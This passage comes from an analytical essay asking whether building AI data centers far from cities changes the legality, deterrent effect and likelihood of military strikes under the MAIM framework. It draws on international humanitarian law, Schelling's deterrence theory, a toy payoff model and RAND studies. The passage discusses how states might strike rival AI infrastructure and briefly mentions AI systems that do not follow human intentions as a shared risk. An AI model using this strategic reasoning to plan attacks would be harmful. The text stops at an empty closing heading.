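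Some lawyers and campaigners would restrict strikes further. Moffett and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, argue that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They consider attacks on data centers generally illegal. SMEX, a digital rights organization based in Beirut, also holds that data centers should not be lawful targets. Neither is the majority view, but a government that needs to persuade allies would have to answer such criticism.

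Indirect harm would matter most at an isolated site. Klonowska and Schmitt say that the attacker must count foreseeable deaths, injuries and physical damage, including those caused by the loss of medical services. The attacker need not count inconvenience, such as people in Dubai being unable to open their banking apps, unless it leads to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a working system counts when nobody is physically hurt. Moffett and Travers would give more weight to disrupted public services such as water and transport.

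The attacker has to consider only the effects it could foresee, and cloud companies keep secret which services run where. A hospital that depends on the site may receive less protection because the attacker doesn't know the hospital uses it. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicize the civilian harm that an attack could cause.

Lawyers also disagree about whether data are an "object". If they are, the permanent loss of patients' records counts as damage to civilian property. Otherwise, only the broken servers and any resulting physical harm count. UNIDIR raises the possibility that military data could be a lawful target, which could matter for AI because a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are data. An enemy might then claim a right to attack any building that held a copy of a military model, including one in a city.

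Moving this shared site to the desert would protect its neighbors and so make proportionality easier to satisfy. It would not change the servers, the patients or the data, or whether the site is a military objective.

### Does the law recommend remote siting?

Article 58 of the Protocol also imposes duties on the country that owns the target. That country must, to the maximum extent feasible, avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas and move civilians away from those that exist. Customary law contains a similar duty, which the Pentagon's manual accepts. For a data center that trains military AI, these duties are close to a legal recommendation of remote siting. Moffett and Travers compare such a data center to a munitions factory, which a state should not put in a residential area.

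The duty in Article 58 concerns military objectives, so it doesn't cover a purely civilian data center. A government may choose to keep commercial AI projects away from cities, but the law doesn't require it. A government that expects the armed forces to take over a commercial campus later would still have a good reason to build it away from cities, since moving it at that point would be nearly impossible.

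Several lawyers want states to separate military from civilian computing. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest using dedicated military data centers, as South Korea does, or at least keeping military work off servers that store health or banking data. Buzatu makes a similar proposal. Hickey and colleagues doubt that many companies can currently separate the two, and UNIDIR leaves open whether the law requires physical separation. A dedicated military campus in a remote place would protect civilians best. It would also be the easiest data center to attack lawfully, since an enemy would have little doubt about its military use and a strike would endanger few civilians.

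A nuclear reactor beside the data center would make a strike harder to justify legally. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I generally prohibits attacks on nuclear power stations, and on military objectives near them, if the attack might release radiation that severely harms civilians. The exception is when the station or objective gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. Under the same article, governments must try to avoid putting military objectives near such stations, so a country should not use a reactor to protect a military data center. States outside the Protocol, including the United States, have only a looser customary duty to take particular care in such attacks.

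Article 51(7) forbids using the presence of civilians to shield a military objective from attack. The owner's reasons matter, as in the moral argument, so a government might break this rule by keeping a military data center in a city to discourage an attack. The attacker would still have to count nearby residents when judging proportionality, because one side's violation does not release the other from its duties.

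The objection to remote siting therefore has little legal support as a reason to keep military AI in cities. A government that kept it there would be neglecting a duty to its own civilians and might be using those civilians as shields. Keeping civilian data centers in cities would be lawful, but an enemy has no right to bomb civilian data centers in cities or at remote sites.

Remote siting removes more legal difficulty for an attacker during a war than in peacetime. During a war, a strike on a military campus that would be disproportionate in a city could be lawful at a remote site. In peacetime, a preventive strike would almost certainly violate the UN Charter wherever the campus was, so moving it would remove only the secondary objection that the strike was disproportionate. A government that had decided to ignore the Charter might still welcome a low death toll, because it would have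 one less violation to explain to its allies.

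## Must a threat be cheap to carry out in order to deter?

The objection's fourth premise is that governments carry out threats more often when doing so is easier. Supporters of MAIM can agree that a remote data center is easier to strike and still expect fewer strikes. If a government believes that its rival would bomb a remote campus, it may stop the project that would provoke the bombing. If the campus is in a suburb, the government might instead dismiss the threat as a bluff and continue the project, and the rival might be desperate enough to attack anyway.

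### Threats too costly to believe

The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out much of this reasoning during the Cold War, observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but some people in France doubted that the United States would fire missiles at Russia to defend France. Firing them would have exposed American cities to a Soviet attack. The more a government would be hurt by carrying out its threat, the more reason its rival has to expect it to back down.

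A footnote in the same chapter describes a case where a milder threat works better. Rioters facing a tank may doubt that its crew would fire the machine guns just to protect the tank. A mildly electrified bumper is a more credible threat because it is less drastic and works automatically. A supporter of MAIM could argue that remote siting similarly makes a missile threat more credible by making the strike less drastic.

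Schelling also describes ways to make a threat believable even when carrying it out would badly hurt the government that made it. The government can commit itself in advance, like a general who burns the bridge behind his army so that it cannot retreat. It can also leave the outcome partly to chance. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) explains that the prospect of a small war in Europe could deter the Soviet Union even if neither side would choose a nuclear war, because any fighting raised the risk that one would start through accident or misjudgment.

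A threat against data centers can therefore deter even if carrying it out would harm the government that made it. A government could publicly promise to bomb any campus where AI systems take over AI research, so that backing down would humiliate it. It could also put its forces on alert, so that its rival fears an accidental war. But a government that has committed itself may feel bound to strike on weak evidence, and putting forces on alert creates a small risk of nuclear war. A government with a usable threat has less need of either method, so anyone who opposes usable threats has to consider that a frightened government without one might turn to them.

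### How likely a strike has to be

Schelling's book includes a formula for how likely punishment has to be for a threat to deter. Suppose the target gains 1 if it defies the threat and escapes punishment, loses X if it defies the threat and is punished, and gets 0 if it complies. If the chance of punishment is *p*, defiance is worth (1 − *p*) − *p*X on average, so the target does better to comply when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + X).

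If a country would lose 99 times as much in a nuclear war as it hoped to gain, a chance of war just above 1% should deter it. Losing a data center is far less harmful. If the builder would lose half as much from a strike as it would gain from winning the race, the chance of a strike has to exceed two-thirds to deter it. A government that visibly dreads killing civilians would struggle to convince its rival that a strike was that likely. MAIM may therefore depend on usable threats much more than nuclear deterrence does.

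Threats under MAIM also have an advantage over nuclear threats, because carrying them out could remove the danger that worried the attacker. Schelling notes that carrying out a threat after it has failed usually hurts both sides, and that the threat's purpose was to deter, not to take revenge. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize that bombing a data center differs from nuclear retaliation, which would not bring anyone back to life. Because the attacker has its own reason to strike, its rival might believe the threat even if the data center is in a suburb.

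That reason to strike also makes the threat more dangerous. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, contrasts brute force, which succeeds when used, with the power to hurt, which is "most successful when held in reserve". A strike on a data center can be both, so a government that gave up on deterring its rival could still gain by destroying the chips.

### The usability paradox

*Living with Nuclear Weapons*, a 1983 book by the Harvard Nuclear Study Group, called the problem the "usability paradox". Nuclear weapons must be usable enough to deter an enemy, but not so usable that somebody uses them.

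Forty years later, Joseph Nye, a member of the group, returned to the paradox in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023). He writes that it tempts governments to build small weapons, such as the Honest John, a truck-mounted battlefield rocket that the United States deployed from 1954 to 1982, and the neutron bomb of the 1970s, which would have killed people without destroying cities. Nye worries that such weapons make nuclear war look normal while the danger of escalation remains. He also thinks deterrence requires only a modest chance of use. During the Cuban missile crisis (1962), the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, yet even a slight prospect of nuclear war deterred President Kennedy.

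The best-known recent dispute over the paradox began in 2018, when the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review proposed a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles. Outside analysts put its explosive power at less than 10 kilotons, compared with about 90 for the standard version. According to the review, Russia might use a small nuclear weapon in a regional war if it thought the United States could respond only with much larger ones. The smaller American warhead was meant to correct that impression and so make nuclear war less likely.

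Critics thought the new warhead would make nuclear war more likely. George Shultz, a former secretary of state, told senators that "a nuclear weapon is a nuclear weapon" and that using a small one would lead to using bigger ones. Others pointed out that Russian radar operators could not tell which kind of warhead an approaching missile carried. The Navy deployed it around the end of 2019. Joe Biden had called it a bad idea while running for president, but his administration decided to keep it in a 2022 review. As its supporters predicted, the United States has not fired it. This does not refute the critics, who feared what a president would do in a crisis.

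Remote siting involves the same trade-off, since fewer expected deaths would make a threatened strike both more credible and more tempting. But a president considering the low-yield warhead would still have to break the norm against using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945. The norm against bombing data centers is newer and probably weaker, so the prospect of civilian deaths may account for more of an attacker's restraint. Reducing those deaths could therefore increase the temptation to strike more than a smaller warhead does.

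### What a cheap threat reveals about resolve

A builder can't observe directly how determined its rival is, so it has to look for costly signals, which are actions that a bluffing government would avoid. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilize troops. They can also tie their hands by making a threat in public, so that voters will punish them if they back down.

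In *Cheap Threats Has Arrived*, Pfundstein Chamberlain (2016) uses this idea to explain why weak countries so often defy the United States. The post summarizes her book *Cheap Threats*, which examines American threats from 1945 to 2007 and four cases in detail. The United States fights with volunteers and contractors, attacks from a distance, and borrows to pay for its wars, so its threats to use force reveal little about how much it cares. The target expects the United States to carry out the threat and then give up when continuing becomes too expensive.

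This supports the fourth premise because it describes threats that targets believe and still defy. According to Pfundstein Chamberlain, the United States always carried out its compellent threats, which demand that a target change what it is already doing. Her book does not cover deterrent threats, which aim to prevent something new. MAIM's supporters call it deterrence, but Schelling notes that a threat to stop an activity already under way works partly like a compellent one. Companies are already building advanced AI, so Pfundstein Chamberlain's findings may apply to a demand that they stop.

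However, the statistics behind her argument are weak. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of the book, reports that she found a 55% success rate for American compellent threats during the Cold War and 25% afterward, when force had become cheaper. She counted only 19 threats in total, and Sechser disputes three of the Cold War successes. For example, he attributes Syria's withdrawal of its tanks from Jordan in 1970 to mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance, not to the ships the United States had sent to the Mediterranean. If the three cases are counted as failures, the Cold War rate falls to 27%, almost the same as the later rate.

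Sechser draws the opposite conclusion, that force is "not cheap enough". Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, could defy American threats in 2011 because the United States was unwilling to send ground troops, and President Barack Obama had said so publicly. A data center's builder might likewise expect a rival to destroy one remote campus but not to keep bombing every replacement for years.

In a 2020 study, the political scientist Amy Zegart argued that armed drones make threats more credible because they are cheap enough for a government to keep using. She surveyed 259 foreign military officers between 2015 and 2017 and found that costly signals were less credible than scholars had assumed. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she was studying the next generation of drones, which resemble pilotless fighter jets, and expected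 them to help most against countries that have none, which excludes the United States and China.

Kelly Grieco and Wesley Hutto disagree with Zegart about drones. Their article on counterterrorism, summarized in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), concludes that drones do serious damage to terrorist groups but are poor tools for coercing them, partly because low-risk strikes make it harder to credibly threaten force or promise restraint.

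Remote siting fits none of these arguments exactly, because the builder chooses the site. Enemies may infer from American efforts to avoid casualties that the United States lacks the will for a long fight, but a Chinese company's decision to build in a desert reveals nothing about American resolve. Remote siting does give the builder less evidence of that resolve, because a government that threatens a strike despite expecting 70 deaths seems more determined than one that expects ten. However, the government expecting ten deaths could more easily repeat the strike.

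### The promise not to strike

A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying will keep the target safe. Schelling's example is a person with a gun who threatens to shoot someone if they come closer. The warning works only with the implied promise "And if you stop I won't." Scholars call this promise assurance. Under MAIM, a builder that gives up its most dangerous work has to believe that its rivals will then leave its data centers alone.

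A promise to spare a builder that complies is easier to believe when a strike would also hurt the attacker. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Reid Pauly's book on coercion, explains why scholars have often taken this assurance for granted. Punishment usually hurts the punisher too, so a government that already has what it wanted should have no reason to carry it out. Remote siting weakens this reasoning. If a rival could destroy a campus with little harm to itself, it might do so even after the builder had stopped, just to be safe or to gain a commercial lead. Placing a data center in a city therefore protects a builder that complies as well as one that races, because a strike would endanger the people living nearby.

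*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) calls the wider problem the assurance dilemma, meaning that making a threat more credible makes the promise of restraint less credible. Its main cases are nuclear programs. In the 1990s, Iraq destroyed its weapons programs under pressure, but its leaders came to believe that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or without them.

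Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq. Pauly finds that the invasion made Qaddafi demand more assurances, and that the deal depended on American and British efforts to provide them, so fear of being invaded next does not fully explain his decision. Eight years later, American and British aircraft helped overthrow him. Any government considering dismantling an AI project under threat would probably remember that.

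One of Pauly's cases suggests that a severe threat can produce a partial concession without assurance. After the invasion of Iraq, Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons although nobody had promised to spare it. But it also moved its program underground and toward work that it could more easily deny. A threatened AI company might likewise close its most visible project and continue in secret.

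Pauly also notes that a target may face several enemies. An American company that satisfied China might still have to fear Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. A remote site makes a strike easier for every potential attacker, including those that have not promised restraint.

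In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested part of this theory on 1,028 Americans in 2018. Participants read a scenario set in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognize China's claim to islands controlled by Japan, and threatened to confront American forces in the region if the United States refused. They varied whether China or the United States was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam.

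When China was stronger, people found its threat about 0.4 points more credible on a five-point scale and its promise of restraint about 0.2 points less credible. Overall, they became less willing to resist, so the first effect outweighed the second. A record of keeping the agreement with Vietnam made people about 13% less willing to resist, without making the threat any less credible. Cebul and colleagues warn that the balance could reverse if people already found the threat very credible, because extra power would then add little to the threat's credibility but still reduce the promise's.

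The experiment varied military strength, not the number of deaths an attack would cause, but the same reasoning should apply to both. A usable threat combined with a long record of not attacking builders who comply might work well, but MAIM would start without that record.

In some disputes the missing record might not matter much. Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, use a mathematical model to argue that threats are widely useful, while assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. A builder that was sure its rival wanted to prevent only one kind of AI research might need little reassurance, but one that expected an attack whatever it did would have good reason to race faster. Schelling makes this point about surprise attack, where an enemy that thinks war is coming anyway has more reason to strike first.

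### A model of remote siting and deterrence

In a simple model with illustrative numbers, a more usable threat can lead to either more strikes or fewer. A builder decides whether to race for superintelligence, and a rival then decides whether to bomb the builder's campus.

- The builder gains 10 from racing if there is no strike and loses 5 if there is one. If it stops, it gets 0.
- The attacker gains B by destroying the campus of a builder that is racing.
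- A strike costs the attacker 4 in civilian casualties if the campus is in a city and 0 if it is remote.
- Retaliation also costs the attacker something. The builder doesn't know how much, and considers every value from 0 to 10 equally likely.

The attacker strikes if B is greater than the casualty cost and the retaliation cost combined. If B is 6 and the campus is in a city, the attacker strikes only if the retaliation cost is less than 2, and the chance of that is 0.2. In general, the chance of a strike is (B − casualty cost)/10. The builder races as long as this chance is below two-thirds, the same threshold that Schelling's formula gives when X is 0.5.

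| Attacker's benefit (B) | Site | Chance of a strike on a racing builder | Average value of racing | Builder's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | City | 0.2 | 7 | Races |
| 6 | Remote | 0.6 | 1 | Races |
| 8 | City | 0.4 | 4 | Races |
| 8 | Remote | 0.8 | −2 | Stops |

When B is 6, the fourth premise is correct. Moving the campus triples the chance of a strike, but racing is still worth the risk, so the builder continues and the attacker often carries out its threat. MAIM's supporters are correct when B is 8, because moving the campus raises the chance of a strike from 0.4 to 0.8 and racing is no longer worthwhile, so the builder stops and the attacker has no racing project to strike.

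Greater usability can therefore lead to more strikes or fewer, depending on whether it raises the risk enough to make the builder give up. In this model, a remote site does that only if B is above about 6.7. Below that value, remoteness only adds strikes. The most dangerous threat falls just short of deterring the builder. If B is 6.6, for example, the builder of a remote campus still races and has a 66% chance of being bombed.

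Moving the campus can reduce deaths even if it leads to more strikes. If a strike kills 70 people in a city and 10 at a remote site, as assumed earlier, moving the campus when B is 6 would lower the average toll from 14 deaths (0.2 × 70) to 6 (0.6 × 10). However, a 1-in-100,000 risk of the wider war considered earlier would cancel that benefit.

### Mistaken strikes

A government may also bomb a builder that has complied. Schelling compares this risk to the risk that a watchdog will bite an innocent passerby. If making the dog quicker to bite trespassers also makes it bite more passersby, its owner should not want it as fierce as possible.

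Suppose the attacker has a 10% chance of mistaking a compliant builder for one that is racing, and then decides whether to strike as it would against any builder it believes is racing. The attacker is then one-tenth as likely to strike a compliant builder as a racing one.

| Attacker's benefit (B) | Mistaken strike, city campus | Mistaken strike, remote campus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2% | 6% |
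| 8 | 4% | 8% |

Remote siting makes mistaken strikes on compliant builders more likely in both cases, including the one where it deters racing. When B is 8, a builder that would have raced in the city and faced a 40% chance of a strike now stops and faces an 8% chance. But for a company that never intended to race, the risk doubles from 4% to 8%.

Mistaken strikes also weaken deterrence, because they make stopping less safe. If a mistaken strike lowers the builder's payoff by 5, the chance of a strike on a racing builder has to exceed about 69% to make it stop, up from 67%. This small increase doesn't change any of the choices in the first table. But if the attacker mistook compliant builders for racing ones more than half the time, even an 80% chance of a strike would no longer stop the race. Good intelligence would then strengthen deterrence more than a threat that was cheaper to carry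 out.

In the model, a threat can also be more usable than it needs to be. When B is 8, a 70% chance would stop the builder as surely as an 80% chance and would cause fewer mistaken strikes. Remote siting doesn't allow that fine adjustment, because a government that moves a campus into the desert can't choose how much easier its rivals will find it to attack.

### What the model leaves out

The result depends on numbers that nobody knows, and small changes can reverse it. The model assumes retaliation is equally severe wherever the campus is. If a remote strike provoked less anger, so that the attacker's loss from retaliation ranged from 0 to 8 instead of 0 to 10, the chance of a strike when B is 6 would rise from 60% to 75%, and the builder would stop. The model also assumes that a strike would work and that both governments weigh gains and losses calmly. It leaves out escalation, except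 in the estimate of deaths.

The model also assumes, for simplicity, that the attacker always trusts its intelligence. When B is 8 and the campus is remote, the builder always stops, so every report that it is racing must be false. An attacker that understood this would ignore the reports, but then the builder could race safely. In a more realistic model, builders would sometimes race and attackers would sometimes act on the reports, so some builders that really were racing would still be struck even if the threat were usable.

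The builder can also do more than race or stop. It could add air defenses, spread its work over several campuses, hide part of it, threaten severe retaliation, or try to finish before the attacker is ready. Each of these would reduce the chance of a successful strike or the value of waiting, and the builder has more reason to try them when the threat is easier to carry out.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a contest in which each can sabotage the other. In the simplest version, both would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Allowing pre-emptive strikes makes the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes more likely when Root's model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI systems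 that do not follow human intentions. The model of remote siting has no such shared danger, and assumes that the builder would be happy to win the race if nobody bombed it.

Perhaps the model's most important omission is what the builder loses by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who object that a country that halts its AI program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. If the builder lost 5 in the model by stopping, the same as from a strike, it would do better to race unless a strike were certain. Making the threat more usable would then only lead to more strikes.

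Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can still discourage the most dangerous methods, such as handing AI research over to AI, and push a rival toward safer ones. It could also force the rival to spend money on protection instead of research. The threat can push a rival toward safer methods only if the attacker leaves safer projects alone, because the rival has little reason to give up one kind of research unless it expects to keep most of its AI program without facing further demands.

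## What else holds a state back from striking a nuclear-armed rival's data centers?

A government may have several reasons not to bomb a data center, each sufficient on its own, in which case removing one would not change its decision. The objection's third premise is that fear of killing civilians is sometimes the deciding reason, so that a government that would spare a data center in a suburb would bomb one in a desert. This is doubtful when the target state has nuclear weapons, because the attacker must also fear retaliation and may not expect the strike to achieve much.

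### When leaders might attack

The most direct study of the question comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether leaders might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance at a broad range of tasks. They worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. RAND published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter that quotes it at length, the likelihood of an attack depends on four variables:

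- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the different ways of preventing it would work
- what those methods would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because war is coming or because the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

Deaths at a data center would count against a strike, as would retaliation and lost trade. The choice of site can also affect how well a strike works, but not the study's other two variables. The most dangerous beliefs in the study concern the balance of power. An attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country to keep its lead.

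The death toll could matter only to a leader who was partly convinced of all this, and who feared a rival's AI but was not sure the danger justified a war. A fully convinced leader would think the country's independence was at stake and would probably accept 70 deaths as readily as 10, while one who believed none of it would have no reason to strike.

There may be many such leaders. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists what an adversary of the United States might doubt: whether AI can give one country decisive superiority, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether it would then threaten other countries' survival. An adversary might also expect to catch up later. The paper concludes that even partial reassurance could keep such an adversary below the threshold for war. If so, a modest fall in the expected death toll could push the adversary over that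 threshold.

Experts disagree widely about how close governments are to that threshold. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and the RAND study at the low end. Burdette and three colleagues have also written an essay on six ways AI could cause a war, though according to its title, AI probably won't. RAND's summary of the essay lists preventive war as one of the six.

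Burdette and Demelash also found that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Because the United States is ahead, an American attack on Chinese data centers is more likely than the reverse, which is the case most writers on MAIM discuss. This helps the third premise a little, because the evidence that civilian deaths reduce support for war comes mostly from Americans, and because a country that already had AGI might have less to fear from the country it attacked. But only the location of Chinese data centers would then matter, and moving American ones to Texas ranches would not affect an American president's decision.

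### Fear of retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a threat of retaliation could deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as a warning that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China would risk nuclear war by hacking an American AI project, bombing one would presumably be riskier still. Chinese leaders might prefer the possibility of American domination to that risk.

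Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so the victim may see an attack on it as more hostile than the attacker intended. The United States could make a potential attacker more afraid of such a reaction by publicly committing to severe retaliation.

This fear can easily outweigh concern for the people near a data center. Suppose Chinese leaders thought a strike had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill 10 million Chinese citizens. Striking would mean accepting an expected loss of 10,000 of their own people. In the illustration used earlier, moving a finished campus out of the city saved 60 American lives in a night strike. Leaders willing to accept an expected loss of 10,000 Chinese lives would be unlikely to call off a strike to spare 60 Americans.

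Leaders don't always reason by adding up expected deaths, though, and reluctance to kill civilians overlaps with fear of retaliation. The attacked state would be under less pressure to avenge ten technicians than a whole neighborhood, so remote siting may weaken both restraints. A critic therefore can't assume that fear of retaliation would stop the attack wherever the campus was.

Many people would regard any missile strike on American soil as an act of war, even if it killed nobody. The United States would also have lost some of its most valuable machines, and it might retaliate to discourage another attack.

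### What Delaney's estimates imply

Delaney puts the chance of the whole MAIM sequence at about 25%. His first estimate is a 70% chance that China comes to fear disempowerment, and his second is a 60% chance that it would then act forcefully. The choice of site mainly affects the second.

Delaney thinks China has a strong strategic reason to act but may find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin. The United States could also add computing power gradually, without ever giving China an obvious occasion to act.

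He thinks deterrence can work without a clear red line. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, he argues, but the possibility still restrains it. China could also start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show the United States what China would not tolerate. A comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article defends MAIM and proposes a specific red line, using thousands of AIs to carry out fully automated AI research. The commenter expects this to take months and to be visible to rivals.

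None of these difficulties depends on how many people live near the data center. Delaney gives no breakdown, but suppose missile strikes account for 5 of the 60 percentage points in the second estimate, and moving every large campus to the countryside would raise that to 6. The chance that China both feared disempowerment and fired missiles would then rise from 3.5% to 4.2%. Nobody can forecast such an event precisely enough to confirm or rule out a change that small.

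### Doubt that a strike would work

Even a state willing to risk retaliation would consider what it would gain from a strike. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

A quantitative model posted on LessWrong in 2026 estimates how much later a country would reach superintelligence if its AI compute were attacked. It starts with forecasts of how fast each country will add chips and how quickly AI software will improve, then removes some of the chips and calculates the delay. The scenarios differ in the share of the country's compute that the attacks destroy, whether they also damage the supply of new chips, whether they happen once or continue, and whether the country pools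 its surviving chips in one project.

The attacks delayed superintelligence but never stopped it permanently. No attack during the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years in any scenario. Even destroying 90% of existing chips once, without damaging the supply of new ones, had little effect on the schedule, because the victim was adding more computing power each year than the year before. An attacker would have to hit dozens of sites to cause a delay of several years.

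Pooling chips reduces the delay further. In the model, a government can give nine-tenths of its surviving chips to the leading company and have it use them only for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of a large one-time attack. After a lighter attack, the leading company could have more chips for research than if nobody had attacked, because it would receive its competitors' chips.

These results assume that the victim keeps building data centers on its original schedule, although the author admits that private investors might refuse to pay for buildings that could be bombed. They also assume that AI software keeps improving, and improves faster as AI takes over research, and that China's share of the world's AI compute starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack. The model counts only the loss of chips, not deaths among researchers or the wider disruption of a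 war. The delay could be much longer than the model predicts if the victim's government became afraid to keep building or investors withdrew.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion without a numerical model. They think deterrence could slow AI development but probably not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips don't depend on any one building.

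A delay of a year or two might still tempt a government that expected to lose its independence within months, since it could use the time to catch up or negotiate. But the model's author points out that the delay would be less useful than the same amount of time in peace. The victim would have proof that its rival was dangerous, and would probably move its work into protected sites under military control.

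### Small strikes and large ones

The modeler thinks a Chinese strike would be much more plausible if it were small. If destroying a handful of data centers could set the United States back several years, China could present the attack as a limited action and offer to negotiate, and the United States would find full-scale retaliation harder to justify. China might not even need missiles, since people working inside the sites could do the damage. Judging by the model, this opportunity doesn't exist at present, because China would have to destroy too many sites.

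Having to strike dozens of sites affects the third premise in two ways. Remote siting would save many more lives. At the earlier tolls of 70 deaths per city campus and 10 per remote one, night strikes on 40 finished campuses would kill 2,800 people if all were in cities and 400 if all were remote. But 40 strikes on a nuclear power's territory would also look like the start of a general war, and leaders willing to risk that have already accepted a danger far greater than 2,800 deaths. In the survey about bombing Iran's Bushehr plant, Americans also barely distinguished between 500 deaths and 5,000.

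Civilian deaths could more easily influence a decision about striking only one or two sites, since the risk of general war might be lower. But such a strike would gain very little time. The death toll is therefore most likely to be decisive if a country keeps so much of its best compute in a few places that a small strike would achieve a lot. A policy of remote siting could make compute either more or less concentrated.

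### Concentration

A government could follow the advice to build far from cities by approving three enormous campuses in the desert or 40 smaller ones across the countryside. Both plans would endanger fewer neighbors, but the first would give an attacker far fewer targets to hit. Companies already have reasons to build very large sites, including the need for chips to communicate quickly and the difficulty of getting power and permits.

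According to Clark, the RAND study recommends fortifying data centers, spreading them over many places and building in spare capacity, so that an attacker could not halt the work by destroying a handful of them. In another RAND publication, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the AI industry more resilient, to avoid strategic disaster however AI develops. Neither recommendation requires data centers to be near people. A country that built many small rural sites, with spare capacity at each, could protect civilians and still leave an attacker with little to gain.

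Supporters of MAIM have a reason to resist this. MAIM works only if rivals can disable each other's AI projects, and the comment defending it suggests that states which value this mutual vulnerability might agree to centralize their compute and leave it unhardened. Remote data centers would then be concentrated enough to make a small strike worthwhile. The objection is much stronger against this version of the policy than against remote siting alone.

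### Visibility and defense

Satellites can already see the giant campuses in cities, though new construction may be easier to notice in a desert. But an attacker needs to know what the computers inside are doing, and a picture of the building does not show that. Wildeford and Delaney note that a rival might have trouble judging how dangerous an AI was even if its development were public. They add that a country could also move the work underground or split it among many sites.

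A state that attacks a rival's data centers risks bombing the wrong one. In an example from *Against racing to AGI*, a country starts hiding its most advanced work, and its rival mistakenly concludes that the work is happening in one particular data center. The rival considers firing missiles at it to uphold deterrence. A large, isolated campus would be an obvious place to suspect, and because a strike there would be expected to kill few people, the rival would have one less reason to wait for better information.

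Defending a remote campus could be easier in some respects. A government could close the surrounding land and airspace without disrupting a city, and debris from an intercepted missile would be less likely to fall on houses. But the campus might be far from existing air defenses, so the government would have to provide new ones. Protecting three campuses well is cheaper than protecting 40, which partly offsets the danger of concentrating data centers in a few places.

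Mazarr's plan includes both active defense and hardening, because he wants any attacker to doubt that a first strike would succeed. If a government spent heavily on defending its remote campuses, they could be less attractive targets than undefended ones in cities, even though striking them would kill fewer people. An undefended remote campus would have neither defenses nor a large nearby population to discourage an attack.

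### Cyberattacks or missiles

Remote siting reduces the casualties from missile strikes but not from cyberattacks, so it makes missiles relatively more attractive. This matters little while cyberattacks are easy, because an attacker that can ruin a training run by hacking has no need to fire missiles at the data center.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that cyberattacks and other covert sabotage may stop being an option, leaving only the threat of missiles, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Companies may be able to use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in their own software, and better surveillance could make covert sabotage harder. The paper adds that cyberattacks have seldom caused severe, precisely targeted damage, even in wars between countries that are good at them.

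This could happen even with imperfect security. A single frightened country might see missiles as its last option if it lacked the skill to break in, or if it could break in but not do enough damage to stop the project.

The table shows how the choice of site and the quality of cybersecurity combine for an attacker that wants to stop a project.

| | Campus in a city | Remote campus |
| --- | --- | --- |
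| **Weak cybersecurity** | A cyberattack is much the easiest option | A cyberattack is still the easiest option |
| **Strong cybersecurity** | Every option is costly, and a missile strike may kill many neighbors | A missile strike is the main option left, and kills fewer people |

The objection is most serious for a remote campus with strong cybersecurity. Delaney avoids that combination in his advice to supporters of MAIM by pairing remote sites with less than the highest level of security. Companies may build such campuses anyway, because they are moving to the countryside for land and power and have commercial reasons to keep out thieves. A government that tried to prevent this by leaving security weak would make it easier for spies to steal the models. It could instead add physical defenses as cybersecurity improves, so that missiles do not become the easiest option for an attacker.

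### When civilian deaths could decide the matter

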